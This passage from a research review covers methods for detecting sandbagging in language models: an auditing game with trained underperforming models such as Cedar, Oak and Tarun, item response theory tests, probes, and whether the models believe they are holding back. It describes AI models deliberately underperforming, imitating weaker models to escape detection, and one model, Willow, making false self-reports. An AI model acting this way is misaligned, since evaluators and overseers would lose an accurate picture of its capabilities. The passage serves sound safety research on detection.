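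*AuditBench* describes an earlier game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those teams didn't have to clear any benign models, whereas false accusations were the most common error in this blinded test.

### Combining tests for sandbagging

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looks for sandbagging in a model's pattern of answers, using tests that compensate for each other's weaknesses. One test checks whether the pattern is plausible for any honest model, given how other models answered the same questions. A model that fails easy questions while getting hard ones right would look abnormal. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of honest models, this test catches selective sandbagging but mostly misses a model that underperforms uniformly, because its answers look like those of an ordinary weaker model. Another test catches uniform sandbagging by measuring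 how far the model's overall ability has dropped from an honest baseline.

Flagging a model whenever either test does would cover more kinds of sandbagging but also produce more false alarms. If each test had a false positive rate of 10% and their errors were independent, together they would flag 19% of honest models. Cedar would probably still be hard to catch, because it imitated a real weak model and the investigators had no honest version of Cedar to use as a baseline.

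Dyer and colleagues proposed a more formal way to combine behavioral evidence in 2025, which is to calculate likelihood ratios from a model's sequence of actions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) lists the proposal among earlier approaches to detection, though nobody had yet tested it on real models.

An agent can fail a hacking exercise without saying anything false, so a lie detector may have no false statement to detect. Asking a follow-up question, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did in their sabotage tests, would produce a statement for a probe to check, but Taylor and colleagues list probes on follow-up questions among the methods they didn't try.

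### Do these models believe they are underperforming?

The game's answer key recorded only a gap in performance, not whether the model represented itself as holding back. Taylor and colleagues doubt that Cedar and Oak represented themselves this way, since training a model to imitate a weaker one may give it only a reflex. They place these models between benign models that underperform by accident and models that scheme.

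Cedar's probe scores are the best evidence on the other side. But they were higher during sandbagging even when Cedar answered correctly, so the probe wasn't simply detecting that Cedar knew a particular answer was false. The probe may have detected a general intention to underperform, or just a state in which Cedar answers as a less reliable character would.

Cedar's response to incentives fits a reflex somewhat better than a deliberate choice. One of the team's prompts promised 1,000 points for a correct answer and threatened to take away 10,000 for obvious sandbagging. Others appealed to the model's reputation or pride. A model that was choosing to hold back might have stopped, but prompting had little effect on Cedar. This is only weak evidence, because a model determined to hide its ability would also have ignored these prompts.

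In the practice game, a sandbagger called Tarun was trained on examples of deliberate underperformance. It made mistakes that looked intentional, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two, and the investigators rated it 91% likely to be sandbagging. They gave only 49% to another sandbagger, which was trained on the real mistakes of weaker models. Taylor and colleagues see this as weak support for the idea that models are easier to catch when they understand that they are sandbagging. But Tarun's clumsy mistakes could explain the difference whether or not it understood this.

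Training on a demonstration also can't show whether the coding model believed its earlier repair was faulty when it said it was 95% sure. Suppose the model's repairs often fail on leap years, and training on one correct example makes nearly all of them work. The programmer would learn only that the model had already been able to write correct code.

Cooney and colleagues' mathematics models, which write in their reasoning that they intend to underperform, are more likely to have such a belief. Taylor and Bloom also describe Willow, a model that wasn't ready in time for the game and is more likely than Cedar or Oak to think of itself as sandbagging. Willow's self-reports won't help much in determining whether it does, because when Cooney and colleagues questioned it, it correctly admitted that it was trained to underperform on certain tests but also falsely said that it was trained to attack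 humanity.
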